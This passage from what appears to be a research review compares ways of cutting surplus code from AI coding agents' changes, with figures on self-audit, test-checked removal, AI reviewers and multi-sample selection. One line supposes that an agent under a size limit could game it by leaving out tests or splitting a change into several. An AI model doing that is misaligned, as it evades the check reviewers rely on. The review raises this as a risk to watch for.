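| Method | Share of removed blocks that were unneeded | Share of unneeded blocks removed | Changes that still solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | – | – | 97.3% |
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Removal checked by tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

Stopping early reduced the number of code blocks by only 2%, because agents had already written most of the surplus by the time the tests passed.

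Removing code and checking the result with tests found the most surplus, but more than half of the 863 blocks deleted this way were needed. Most of the mistakes involved behaviour that no available test covered. In the phone example, a tool that worked line by line could delete the error message for invalid numbers if no test included an invalid number. The method could also be applied to only 2,495 of 6,724 changes, because the others lacked suitable tests.

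The self-audit was safer, but it missed nearly two thirds of the surplus. About a third of what it removed was needed, so a developer would still have to check the deletions. It might be more useful as a list of questions for the author than as an automatic step.

### AI reviewers and multiple attempts

An AI reviewer can send code back to be shortened before a person sees it, but its judgment may be unreliable. Mokhova and colleagues asked models to state which style they preferred, then to choose between two pieces of code. GPT-5 mini's choices matched its stated preference only 25% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's matched 27%.

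Kadam compared an AI reviewer, planning, self-revision and requests for quality with a simpler method that used the same amount of computing. In the simpler method, the model wrote 4, 8 or 16 solutions and a program chose one, relying heavily on automatic code checkers. This usually matched or beat the other methods on measures that the program did not use to choose. A method that uses several attempts can therefore look effective just because it gets more chances.

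Asking a model to fix the issues the checkers reported reduced their number. But an AI judge rated the resulting code lower for every model, and on one older benchmark the share of correct solutions fell by up to 9.94 percentage points. This drop in correctness did not appear on newer problems that the models could not have seen in training. Drawing more solutions also made two of the four models less likely to end up with a correct one.

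Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 51 scored better than a single attempt on their main goal, but only one clearly beat choosing among several solutions, and chance alone would produce about one such win. The goals included speed and security as well as maintainability, so the results aren't only about bloat.

### Advice without a direct test

A team could run a duplicate detector on each change and send any matches back to the agent. This should catch close copies, but it could also push the agent to merge pieces of code that need to differ. No experiment covered here measured whether this feedback reduces duplication in agents' work.

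Limits on the size of a change are also largely untested as a remedy. FrontierCode uses them to grade agents, but that doesn't show how agents would respond to a limit in everyday work. An agent could meet the limit by leaving out tests or by splitting one overbuilt change into three. Counting tests separately would keep the limit from discouraging them, but reviewers would still have to watch for split changes.

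Goel and colleagues recommend removing unneeded blocks from the example solutions that companies use to train models. This targets the stage where most surplus code appears, when the model writes the fix. But in their own results, automatic removal easily deleted needed code, including checks, and a model trained on the trimmed examples might learn to leave out those checks too.
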